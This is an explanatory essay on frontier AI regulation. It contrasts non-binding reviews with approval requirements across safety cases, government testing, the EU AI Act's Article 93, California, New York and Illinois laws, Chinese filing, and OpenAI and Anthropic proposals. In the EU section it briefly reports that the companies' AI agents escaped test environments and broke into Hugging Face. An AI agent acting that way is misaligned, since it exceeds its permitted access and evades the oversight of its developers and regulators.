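# Review without a veto: how safety cases, pre-release audits and government testing of frontier AI differ from approval

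## What separates a review from an approval in law?

In AI regulation, a pre-release review is an examination of a model, or of documents about it, by someone other than the company that built it, before that company releases it. An approval is a decision by a public authority without which the release is unlawful. Officials may read the same documents and run the same tests in both cases, but if the examination goes badly or is never finished, the company may still release a model that is subject only to review, and may not release one that needs approval.

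Reviews and approvals both bear on the release decision, which is whether and on what terms to make a model available outside the developer. A developer might sell access over the internet, restrict it to a few customers, or publish the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) for anyone to download. Most of the debate concerns frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts as frontier any general-purpose model or system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best in existence. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) instead defines frontier models by their general-purpose use, costly development, capabilities open to misuse, and risks to society's wider systems. The first definition is awkward to write into a statute because a model can stop being frontier without changing, when others overtake it.

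### What a reviewer examines

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries already write them. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, distinguish a safety case from a file of test results or a checklist of good practice. It has to argue for an outcome, and the reader starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe. Their paper sketches one for a frontier system. An adaptation for an imaginary Model M and a single risk, biological weapons, could run to five lines:

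1. Claim: releasing M adds less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people or more.
2. Setting: anyone with an account can use M over the internet; the weights stay on the developer's servers, and staff look into suspicious use.
3. Argument: M cannot take a novice past any of the steps that now stop novices from making such a weapon, so access to M does not raise the risk.
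4. Evidence: outside biologists identified those steps, and in tests M failed to help with any of them.
5. Expiry: the case lapses after a year of expected improvement in tools and prompting, or once further training uses more than a tenth of the original computing power.

A reviewer could accept every test in line 4 and still reject line 1, since no set of failed tests yields a figure of one in ten million. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), conceded that nobody yet knew how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. The open problems they listed included how to specify the top claim and how to quantify confidence in the argument. Line 3 also fails once a model can help a novice. The developer must then argue that its safeguards hold, which is harder to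 show. Anyone who signs off on a safety case is therefore exercising judgement, and the law has to settle what legal effect that judgement has.

Pre-deployment testing supplies one kind of evidence for a safety case. Testers set the model tasks before release and record what it does. They may work for the developer, a contractor, or a government body such as UK AISI or its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The results show how the model behaves under test conditions, but testers need not decide whether that behaviour is safe enough for release.

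A pre-release audit usually covers more. An outside body examines a model, or the developer's compliance with stated rules, before release. Brundage and colleagues set a demanding standard for these audits, in which auditors with deep access to non-public information verify the developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They grade audits on four levels of assurance, the lowest of which corresponds to the best current practice. They judged the top two levels not yet feasible, including the highest, at which auditors could rule out material deception by the company.

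In supervisory review, a public authority checks whether a company is meeting its legal duties, normally on a continuing basis rather than once per product. Banking is the obvious model, since examiners monitor banks but do not approve each loan. Carpenter and Ezell note that US regulators observe hundreds if not thousands of indicators on each bank every quarter, and that government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

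None of these examinations has a fixed legal effect, and the same safety case could be submitted under either of two regimes that Buhl and colleagues describe. In one, developers must submit safety cases to a regulator that has no formal power to penalise or restrict deployment. In the other, found in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve the safety case before it grants a licence (some British safety laws call that decision "acceptance").

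### Approval and the power to object

Proposals for an "FDA for AI" take their name from the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether new drugs may go on sale. Carpenter and Ezell call the underlying structure approval regulation, in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before some later activity, such as releasing a product, and then uses the data to decide whether the activity may go ahead. Because the regulator can block the activity, it can dictate how firms run the tests. Its standard is also probably higher than the firm's own, so firms test more than they otherwise would. This testing, rather than the agency's decision, accounts for most of the cost.

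Testing can exist without an approval requirement. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, in force from 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report certain test results to the government but did not require them to get permission based on those results.

Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, gives a stricter definition: a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, without a regulator's explicit approval, based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise describe licensing and certification in which companies demonstrate safety before they get permission. Carpenter and Ezell's wording would arguably cover an agency that may block a product but lets everything else through by default, whereas Salvador's would not, because it requires explicit approval.

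The United States has regulated new drugs under both arrangements. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poison used in antifreeze, killed more than 100 people. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But an application took effect automatically unless the FDA ordered otherwise, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *USV Pharmaceutical v. Weinberger* (1973). The agency had 60 days to act, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012). The 1962 amendments gave the FDA 180 days and barred companies from selling a new drug without its affirmative approval.

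A power to object can keep a dangerous product off the market. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, blocked the American sale of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects abroad, while the 1938 rules still applied. But the power works only if someone at the agency uses it in time. When the office was overloaded, drugs reached the market unexamined under the older rule, whereas the newer rule keeps them off the market in the same situation. Requiring approval therefore does more than strengthen the veto, because it shifts the burden of official delay from the people exposed to a bad product to the company and anyone who would have benefited from a good one.

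Congress also deemed "approved" the applications for drugs that were already on sale because the FDA had not objected. The Supreme Court explained that these applications would otherwise have lost effect, since they had not been approved under the new criteria. The FDA then had to check whether the drugs worked, and it withdrew approval from several, including the citrus-extract products at issue before the Court, which their maker had recommended for ailments from bleeding to ulcerative colitis.

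### Five questions for any regime

Since names and procedures are poor guides, it helps to put the same five questions to every law or proposal.

A review is legally an approval if release is unlawful until the reviewer acts. A duty to file documents before release is different, because the company can meet it without any action by the reviewer. The name of a requirement may not show which kind it is. The FDA's main route to market for medical devices is called "premarket notification", but *Premarket Notification 510(k)* explains that a company that has notified the agency may not sell the device until the FDA replies with an order.

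The legal difference between a review and an approval depends on whether the reviewer can forbid the release, and on what grounds. An agency may be able to refuse on the merits, because the product looks too dangerous, or only because the paperwork is incomplete. The FDA can do both with high-risk devices. It refuses to file an application that lacks items on an administrative checklist, according to *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, and it can turn down a complete application whose evidence falls short. An AI agency that could refuse only incomplete paperwork could hold up a developer who skipped a form, but not one who filed a complete and alarming safety case.

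New infant formula is an intermediate case. The manufacturer must send the FDA a submission at least 90 days before marketing the formula, and the agency reviews it and can object. But the FDA's consumer guide *Is It Really 'FDA Approved'?* says the agency does not approve infant formula. If the FDA raises no objection, outsiders cannot tell from the silence alone whether officials examined the submission closely, briefly or not at all.

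One difference is whether the company receives a formal decision that a court can review. A company can challenge a refusal, and the 1962 drug law obliges the FDA either to approve an application or to offer the applicant a hearing. Informal advice usually can't be challenged, because American courts generally review only final agency action. If an official merely urges a company to wait, there is no decision for a judge to set aside, so formality protects developers as well as the public. Mark and Scher regard due-process objections to approval regulation for AI as a minor obstacle, but they still urge regulators to define what entitlement a developer has to build its model and when that entitlement begins.

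The outcome of a review or approval may have no effect on who is liable, or it may help the developer, for instance through a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. The file may also count against the developer later. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could use a safety case after the fact to assess whether a company was negligent in deploying a model. American courts have had to decide how permission affects liability for medical devices, and their answers vary with the grade of permission.

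### One model under four regimes

Suppose the developer of Model M files its safety case with an agency on 1 March and hopes to release M on 1 April. A notification law requires only this filing. Under review without a veto, the agency also tests M and sends the developer its findings, but the developer may release M regardless of the findings. A waiting-period law also bars release for 90 days after a complete filing. An approval law bars release until the agency grants permission.

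| | Notification | Review without a veto | Review with a waiting period | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is release unlawful until the reviewer acts? | No; the developer must file first | No; the developer must file and give access for tests | No; it is unlawful until the 90 days end | Yes |
| Can the reviewer forbid it? | No; it can penalise a missing filing | No; it can only report what it found | Not on the merits; an incomplete filing does not start the clock | Yes, on the merits or for an incomplete file |
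| What does silence mean? | Nothing; release proceeds | Nothing; release proceeds | Release becomes lawful after day 90 | Release stays unlawful |
| Is there a formal decision on release for a court to review? | No | No; the findings are advice | No; a deadline passes | Yes, a grant or a refusal |
| Does the outcome change who is liable? | Not by itself | Not by itself; an ignored warning may be evidence | Not by itself; an ignored warning may be evidence | Only if a statute or the courts give the grant that effect |

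Suppose the agency's testers find on 20 March that M does take a novice past one of the critical steps. Under review without a veto, the developer learns this and may still release M on 1 April. Under the notification law, the agency has not run the test, so the developer releases M on the same day without the warning. The waiting period delays release until the end of May, which gives the developer time to repair M and officials time to look for another legal power. After that, the developer can release M unrepaired, because only the approval law lets the agency refuse.

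Suppose instead that the testers are busy and never open the file. Under the first three laws, M still reaches the public, and the developer could truthfully say it had completed the government's process. Under the approval law, M stays unreleased, however safe it is.

If the agency in the third column could also object on the merits within the 90 days, it would hold a veto. M would then fall under something close to the drug law of 1938, though it would still not need approval. Each of the four laws would also need a rule for what happens when the developer modifies M a month later. Carpenter and Ezell point out that fine-tuning, further training on a narrower set of material, can change a system's risks, and that it is hard to define when a modified system counts as a new one.

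### Permission comes in grades

Even when a company needs official permission, that permission can rest on very different findings, as American medical device law shows. The highest-risk devices, such as mechanical heart valves, generally need premarket approval. According to *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, the FDA grants it only after finding that the application contains enough sound scientific evidence that the device is safe and works for its intended use. The FDA's *PMA Approvals* calls this approval "in effect, a private license".

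Moderate-risk devices, such as many catheters, generally go through the 510(k) process, named after a section of the governing statute. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already lawfully on the market. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and either share its technological characteristics or, if they differ, be as safe and effective without raising different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA usually decides within 90 days. A favourable order "clears" the device, and the company can start selling it immediately.

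The answers to the first three of the five questions are the same for both routes. A device cannot lawfully be sold until the FDA acts, the agency can refuse on substance, and the device stays off the market if the agency does not respond. The routes differ in what the agency has found. The Institute of Medicine's *The 510(k) Clearance Process* (2011) explains that the FDA uses premarket approval to determine whether a device is reasonably safe and effective, whereas it uses 510(k) to determine whether a device is substantially equivalent to another, the predicate, whose safety and effectiveness may never have been assessed. Each predicate may itself have entered the market by comparison with an earlier one, in a chain that runs back to devices on sale in 1976. Of some 50,000 devices that manufacturers listed with the FDA in 2003–2007, 31% had come through 510(k) and 1% through premarket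 approval; 67% were exempt from premarket review.

The FDA disputes the implication that clearance shows little about safety. In *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, it accepts that the standard is comparative but argues that principles of safety and effectiveness underlie every determination. It reports that the average submission is over 1,000 pages long and that fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices undergo a class I or II recall each year. Those figures are relevant to whether cleared devices are safe in practice, but they do not answer the Institute's point about what officials have determined when they clear a device.

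Federal rules distinguish review from approval. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification* (2012), a finding of substantial equivalence "does not in any way denote official approval". In FindLaw's copy from January 2025, the rule also treats any representation that gives the impression of official approval on this basis as misbranding. The distinction is even sharper for tobacco. Nobody may lawfully sell a new tobacco product without FDA authorisation, yet the FDA says that authorisation does not mean the product is safe or "FDA approved".

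Such care over a label makes sense because the public draws conclusions from it. When the FDA approves a drug, its officials have judged that the benefits outweigh the risks for the intended use, and they can be asked to defend that judgement. John Swann, an FDA historian, says in the agency's account of the 1962 amendments that after the law passed people began to expect the government to protect them. They can take an approval to mean that a public authority has accepted responsibility for allowing the product's release. A review without a veto leaves that responsibility with the developer, and anyone who hears "approved" when officials have only reviewed Model M will think those officials made a decision they had no power to make.

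## Can any regulator stop a frontier model's release under the laws now in force?

No frontier AI law in the European Union or the American states requires a developer to get permission before it releases a model. The European Commission comes closest to a veto. Since August 2026 it has been able to ask a developer to restrict a model or take it off the market, and to fine one that refuses. American state officials can seek penalties from a developer that breaks its publication and reporting duties, while the government testers in Britain and the United States can only report what they find. China's written rules require a filing, but in practice companies have waited for the authorities to accept it before they launch a public service. Governments also have older powers outside the laws and agreements compared here, such as export control, that can stop a release for other reasons.

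### What a developer sends to Brussels

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on the providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". (A provider is a company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name.) According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, belongs in this category. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate such a model, including by adversarial testing, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware. A provider that ignores these duties breaks the law even if no official has examined the model, but the article does not require providers to wait for an official's decision before release.

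The first filing can come long before release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. In the same notification, the provider may argue that the model is not dangerous enough to belong in the category. The Commission then formally accepts or rejects that argument, but its decision determines only which duties apply. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from when the model met the threshold, so a provider that released the model in the meantime may already have been in breach.

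The Act obliges providers to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Most of the timetable comes from the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives providers one way to show that they meet Article 55. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company outside the Code has the same legal duties but must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

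Signatories produce two main documents. The first is a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. The company must "confirm" it at least two weeks before putting the model on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The Code's glossary defines a confirmed document as one that has received the approvals required by the applicable governance procedures. In effect, the company approves its own Framework, and the Code requires no other approval.

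The second document, the Model Report, applies the Framework to one model. The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires something close to a safety case. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include all the evaluation results needed to understand the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company must deliver the report by the time it places the model on the market. It can be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding.

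Suppose the developer of Model M has signed the Code and plans to release M, its first model under the Code, on 1 April. The developer must confirm its Framework by 18 March. The AI Office can expect to see the argument for M itself on 1 April, perhaps only in interim form, with the complete evidence about three weeks later. If an official found a flaw in the argument, the public would probably already be using M.

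The Code contains a rule against unsafe releases, but the company itself applies it. Signatories commit to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable under criteria that they set and justify themselves. They must include a safety margin for errors in testing and for later gains in capability. If the risks are not acceptable, the signatory must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess it again. The Framework must also state whether input from governments or other outsiders influences the decision and, if so, by what process. A company could apparently answer that it gives governments no role.

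Even the receipt of a Model Report has some effect. A signatory may treat an existing model as a "safe reference model" for a given risk if, among other conditions, the company judged that model's risks acceptable and the AI Office has received its report. Models on sale before the chapter was published in July 2025 can serve as reference models without a report. If a later model counts as "similarly safe or safer", its developer is exempt from some duties, including giving independent evaluators free access after release. This is much like the 510(k) route for medical devices, except that the FDA rules on the comparison before the device goes on sale. Under the Code, the developer makes the comparison and explains it in its report.

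None of this means that the AI Office has found a model safe, or even that it has found the provider to be complying with the law. Under the Code's first objective, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission's stated aim in the first year was to work with signatories so that models could reach the EU market without delay, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the AI Office decides which models may be released.

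### The power to restrict, withdraw or recall

The Commission's stronger powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A large amendment to the AI Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), became law in July. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the proposal for this amendment postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in sensitive settings, but did not change the powers over general-purpose models.

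Christoph describes three powers that officials would normally use in order. They can demand documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, or the Act's scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk, they can evaluate the model under Article 92. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* summary, they may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then request measures under Article 93.

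The wording of that last power matters. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 93*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, the Commission may act "where necessary and appropriate", and it may request any of these:

- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
- measures to mitigate a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has given officials serious and well-supported grounds to fear a systemic risk across the EU;
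- restriction of the model's availability on the market, withdrawal or recall.

A recall is the most severe measure the Commission can request, yet the article does not expressly require a worrying evaluation first, as it does for a new safeguard. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because the words "necessary and appropriate" allow it to strike down a recall when a safeguard would have been enough.

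Press accounts and officials tend to describe this power as more direct than it is. Article 93 lets the Commission make a request to the provider, which then has to act on it. The headline of Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, is typical, and AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that Brussels could cut off firms' access to the EU market. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Act backs an Article 93 request with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so few developers would treat it as optional. Christoph put the ceiling for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

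Whether the Commission can use Article 93 before a release is less clear. In Stan's summary of the new powers, the Commission evaluates models before release. The Act gives some support for this reading, since the duty to notify can arise during training and the power to "restrict the making available" of a model could apply to one that is not yet available. But withdrawal and recall concern products already in circulation. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market, as in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Even that position may be challenged in court, because some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market.

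The Act probably allows the Commission to try to hold up a launch by a provider that is already in breach, but doing so would be unprecedented. The Commission also has to choose to act. If officials have not read the Model Report, or have read it and are undecided, the developer can go ahead. This is closer to the American drug law of 1938 than to the law of 1962, and weaker than the 1938 law in one respect, because the Act sets no waiting period for officials to decide.

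The AI Office's capacity therefore matters a great deal. AP reported in July 2026 that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. A year earlier, the chairs and vice-chairs who oversaw the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the office's safety unit alone, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the text. In May 2026, Christoph described the unit responsible for systemic-risk models as small, with few independent evaluators to draw on.

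In its first four months with the new powers, the Commission used only the mildest of them, requests for information. It sent the first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to the 29th. Some concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who said that by early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, but a spokesperson said that it had so far only sent requests for information.

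If proceedings follow, the provider gains procedural rights that it lacks while officials are only reading its reports. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, covers written observations on preliminary findings and access to the file. The provider can also challenge a fine in the EU's courts. But if the Commission receives a Model Report and does nothing, it has made no decision that anyone could challenge, including members of the public who think the model should never have been released.

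The Commission could give a developer something resembling a favourable ruling in one way. Before requesting measures, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to mitigate the risk, the Commission may make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. The company could then fairly say that the Commission had closed the matter, but not that it had approved the model, because the declaration concerns whether there are grounds for enforcement.

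### Publication duties in the American states

American state laws rely more on publication and less on confidential supervision. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In June 2026, Illinois's SB 315 had passed the legislature and was awaiting the governor's signature. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared all three with a draft federal bill that month. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and impose their fullest duties only on developers with large revenues.

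Those large developers must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, what they do when a model reaches one, how they secure the model's weights, and how they govern their internal use of models. Before or when they deploy a new frontier model, developers must also publish a transparency report covering basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions, along with risk assessments, third-party involvement and the steps taken to reduce risk. The public gets these documents at the same time as the state. Under the EU Code, by contrast, the AI Office sees the unredacted report, and the company publishes a summary only if, and as far as, this is needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

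Developers must send some information directly to officials. California requires them to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois set a 72-hour deadline and also require large developers to keep up-to-date filings on their ownership and business with a state agency. SB 315 adds audits by independent third parties. None of these provisions requires a developer to wait for a reply before releasing a model, and none gives the recipient the power to block the release.

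Developers can be penalized for breaching their duties. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the other two laws allow up to $3 million for repeated violations. Failing to publish a transparency report is an obvious violation. In California, a large developer can also be penalized for failing to follow its own published framework, which is the closest SB 53 comes to restricting a release.

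Suppose the developer of M has promised in its framework never to release a model that takes a novice past a critical step towards a biological weapon, and its tests on 20 March show that M does. If it still releases M on 1 April, California's attorney general could sue it for breaking the promise. But the developer can change the promise, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A developer with a vaguer framework might release the same model without violating anything, so the law gives companies some reason to promise less.

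New York came close to enacting a stricter rule. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant roughly 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's approach, and the amendments removed the prohibition.

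The lost clause would have made some releases unlawful whatever the developer had promised, and given the attorney general a reason to act against a company even if it had completed all its paperwork. It was not an approval requirement, because no agency would have examined a model beforehand and the developer would have made the first judgement about what was unreasonable. Without the clause, New York's law, like California's, lets a developer release a model that it has truthfully described as dangerous, as long as it has followed its own framework.

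### Testers without regulatory powers

Government testers can know more about an unreleased model than any of these state officials, but they have less legal power over it. The drafting chairs of the EU Code observed that UK AISI "does not even have regulation to enforce", though they admired its technical staff and wanted Brussels to copy how it hired them. Developers give UK AISI access voluntarily, and it cannot compel them if they refuse. The EU's AI Office can demand access and seek a fine if a provider refuses.

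When the British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it said the institute was not a regulator. In its 2024 account of its approach to evaluations, the institute added that its tests were not comprehensive assessments, that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe", and that it was not responsible for the release decisions of the companies whose systems it tested. This denial of an approval role is a statement of policy, which a later government could change without passing a law.

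The American agreements began in August 2024, when CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, arranged access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their release. The British and American institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They described their findings as preliminary because they had limited time and resources. They published their reports after the companies had released the models, so customers deciding on the first day whether to use a model could not consult its report.

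Of these two disclaimers, only the one about responsibility for the release decision makes clear that no official permitted the release. It describes the tester's role, which would stay the same however good the tests became. A tester who calls its results preliminary is warning about the strength of the evidence, and a reader could reasonably infer that a longer and better-funded test would have settled whether the model was fit for release.

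Access to a model can still give testers influence. A developer that learns of a serious flaw before release may fix it, and a company that ignored a government warning would face questions after an accident. But that influence depends on the developer's continued cooperation. The June 2026 executive order, which set up a framework for sharing certain models with the federal government before release, also made participation voluntary.

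### Filing in China

China comes closest to an approval regime, though its rules do not quite describe one. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise the public must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The 2022 algorithm rules, to which the Measures refer, give a provider ten working days after starting the service to file, so on paper this part of the system requires only notification, which can come after launch.

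In practice, however, Baidu, the search company, restricted its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users when it introduced the service in March 2023. It opened the service to everyone at the end of August, once the authorities had let through a first group of companies, and news reports described this as government approval. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has since published lists of the generative AI services that have completed filing. If a company will not launch without a place on the list, filing amounts to de facto licensing, because a delay at the regulator keeps the product from the public just as a refusal would. This applies at least to services aimed at the general public, but not to a model that a Chinese company develops in private or offers only abroad.

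When China's Cyberspace Administration published its first list of registered blockchain services in 2019, it said that filing only recorded information about a service, did not amount to recognition of the company or its products, and was not to be used for commercial purposes. For generative AI, it has instead told providers to display the filed model's name and filing number prominently in their apps. The number helps users check that a service is on the list, but it could also lead them to think that officials have vouched for it. Users would be largely correct to think that officials permitted the launch, since companies in practice wait for the number before launching.

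The answers to the five legal questions compare as follows.

| | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | UK AISI and CAISI agreements | Chinese filing of public services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 | SB 53 in force; RAISE from January 2027; SB 315 awaiting signature in June 2026 | Voluntary | Measures in force since August 2023 |
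| Is release unlawful until the reviewer acts? | No | No; the developer must publish its report by the time of release | No | Not clearly on paper; in practice companies wait |
| Can the reviewer forbid it? | The Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines; use before release is untested | No; officials can seek penalties for breaches of duty | No | In practice yes, by not completing the filing |
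| What does silence mean? | Nothing; release proceeds | Nothing; release proceeds | Nothing; release proceeds | In practice the service does not launch |
| Is there a formal decision on release for a court to review? | Only if the Commission takes measures or imposes a fine | No; a court may hear a penalty case | No; the findings are advice | A successful filing yields a number; a delay yields no decision |
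| Does the outcome change who is liable? | Not by itself; following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance | Not by itself | Not by itself | Not by itself; the provider remains responsible for its service |

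## Who would decide on release under the American proposals of 2026?

Under all the main federal proposals of 2026, the developer would decide whether to release a model. The proposals differ in whether officials could overrule that decision, on what evidence, and how quickly. OpenAI's proposal would give government testers no power to stop a model. Anthropic has offered lawmakers a choice of powers, some of them weak. The main House bill on frontier safety would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), that bill was still in committee in September, and its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November.

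### OpenAI's evaluation with a deadline

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published on 2 June, would replace voluntary testing with a mandatory CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The evaluation would cover their capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk. CAISI could recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

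Congress would also set a deadline, though the blueprint does not specify the number of days. If CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Legally, this is a review with a waiting period, since release would be unlawful until CAISI finished or the time ran out. If CAISI reported on 20 March that Model M could help a novice towards a biological weapon, the developer could still release M on 1 April. But it would have to publish that finding and explain its decision, which few companies would want to do in the week of a launch.

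In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology that borrows the blueprint's title, Khan (2026) argues that "mandatory" here comes close to meaning "advisory". She thinks the scheme amounts to a well-funded government red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) with a disclosure requirement. That seems right about the power to stop a release, but it understates the effect of the waiting period, which would at least delay M's release while the testers worked.

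Her point about timing is harder to answer. The evaluation duty would start only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and the blueprint does not specify who would judge that. Under the blueprint, Congress would also override state laws on the same risks once a "comprehensive federal framework" is in place. If Congress treated passing a statute as enough, California's requirements could lapse years before CAISI was ready to carry out the required evaluations.

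### Would the federal ban make evaluation a badge?

OpenAI also recommends that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that have not undergone "a recognized safety evaluation". The ban would cover government-owned systems and devices, and purchases of products that rely on unevaluated models in sensitive settings, but it would not apply to private customers.

Read literally, the ban depends on whether a model was evaluated, not on the result. M would qualify for government use despite the alarming finding. A harmless model that CAISI had not managed to evaluate by the deadline might not qualify, unless another body's evaluation counted as "recognized". But OpenAI justifies the ban by saying that trusted evaluations help ensure that systems inside government meet appropriate security and safety standards, and evaluations can do that only if somebody acts on the results.

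So the ban would probably let developers present evaluation as a mark of approval, whatever the result. M's developer could truthfully tell a hospital that the government had evaluated M and that federal agencies were free to use it. Publishing the findings would protect a hospital that read them. Congress could fix the problem by specifying the result a model needs before an agency may buy it, but CAISI would then decide who could sell to the federal government. For a developer that depends on federal contracts, an unfavourable evaluation might be almost as effective as a veto.

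### Anthropic's menu of powers

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. Under it, large developers would publish test results when they release a significantly more capable model, and a report on their overall risks at least every six months. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted documents, get access to the most capable models, and publish a review of the latest risk report. The framework does not tie that review to a particular release, so M could be on sale for months before an independent review appeared.

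Anthropic believes there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. It does not settle on one. Among the options, an agency could act when it identified any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not qualified or disinterested enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
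- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed and with safeguards working, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

The remedies are fines, a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrects the violation, and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. Lawmakers could limit the agency's discretion by making it sue for these remedies instead of imposing them, with temporary orders for imminent dangers. They could also let it act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. Anthropic also wants the agency to treat equally capable models alike and wants developers to have a fast route to court.

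Several combinations of these options are much weaker than a duty to obtain approval. A fine makes a release expensive but still possible. A ban on *further* models leaves the model that caused the alarm on the market. If the agency has to sue, M stays available until a judge acts. If the agency may not rely on its own assessment, it would have no remedy when its staff concluded that M is dangerous but the developer and its evaluator concluded otherwise. The words "as deployed" are also a problem, because on a strict reading a finding about an unreleased model would not be a violation.

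Developers also have an incentive to understate risk, because reporting "significant risk" in their own assessments gives the agency grounds to act against them. Anthropic's proposal would penalise intentionally false or materially misleading statements, but a developer can write an optimistic assessment without lying.

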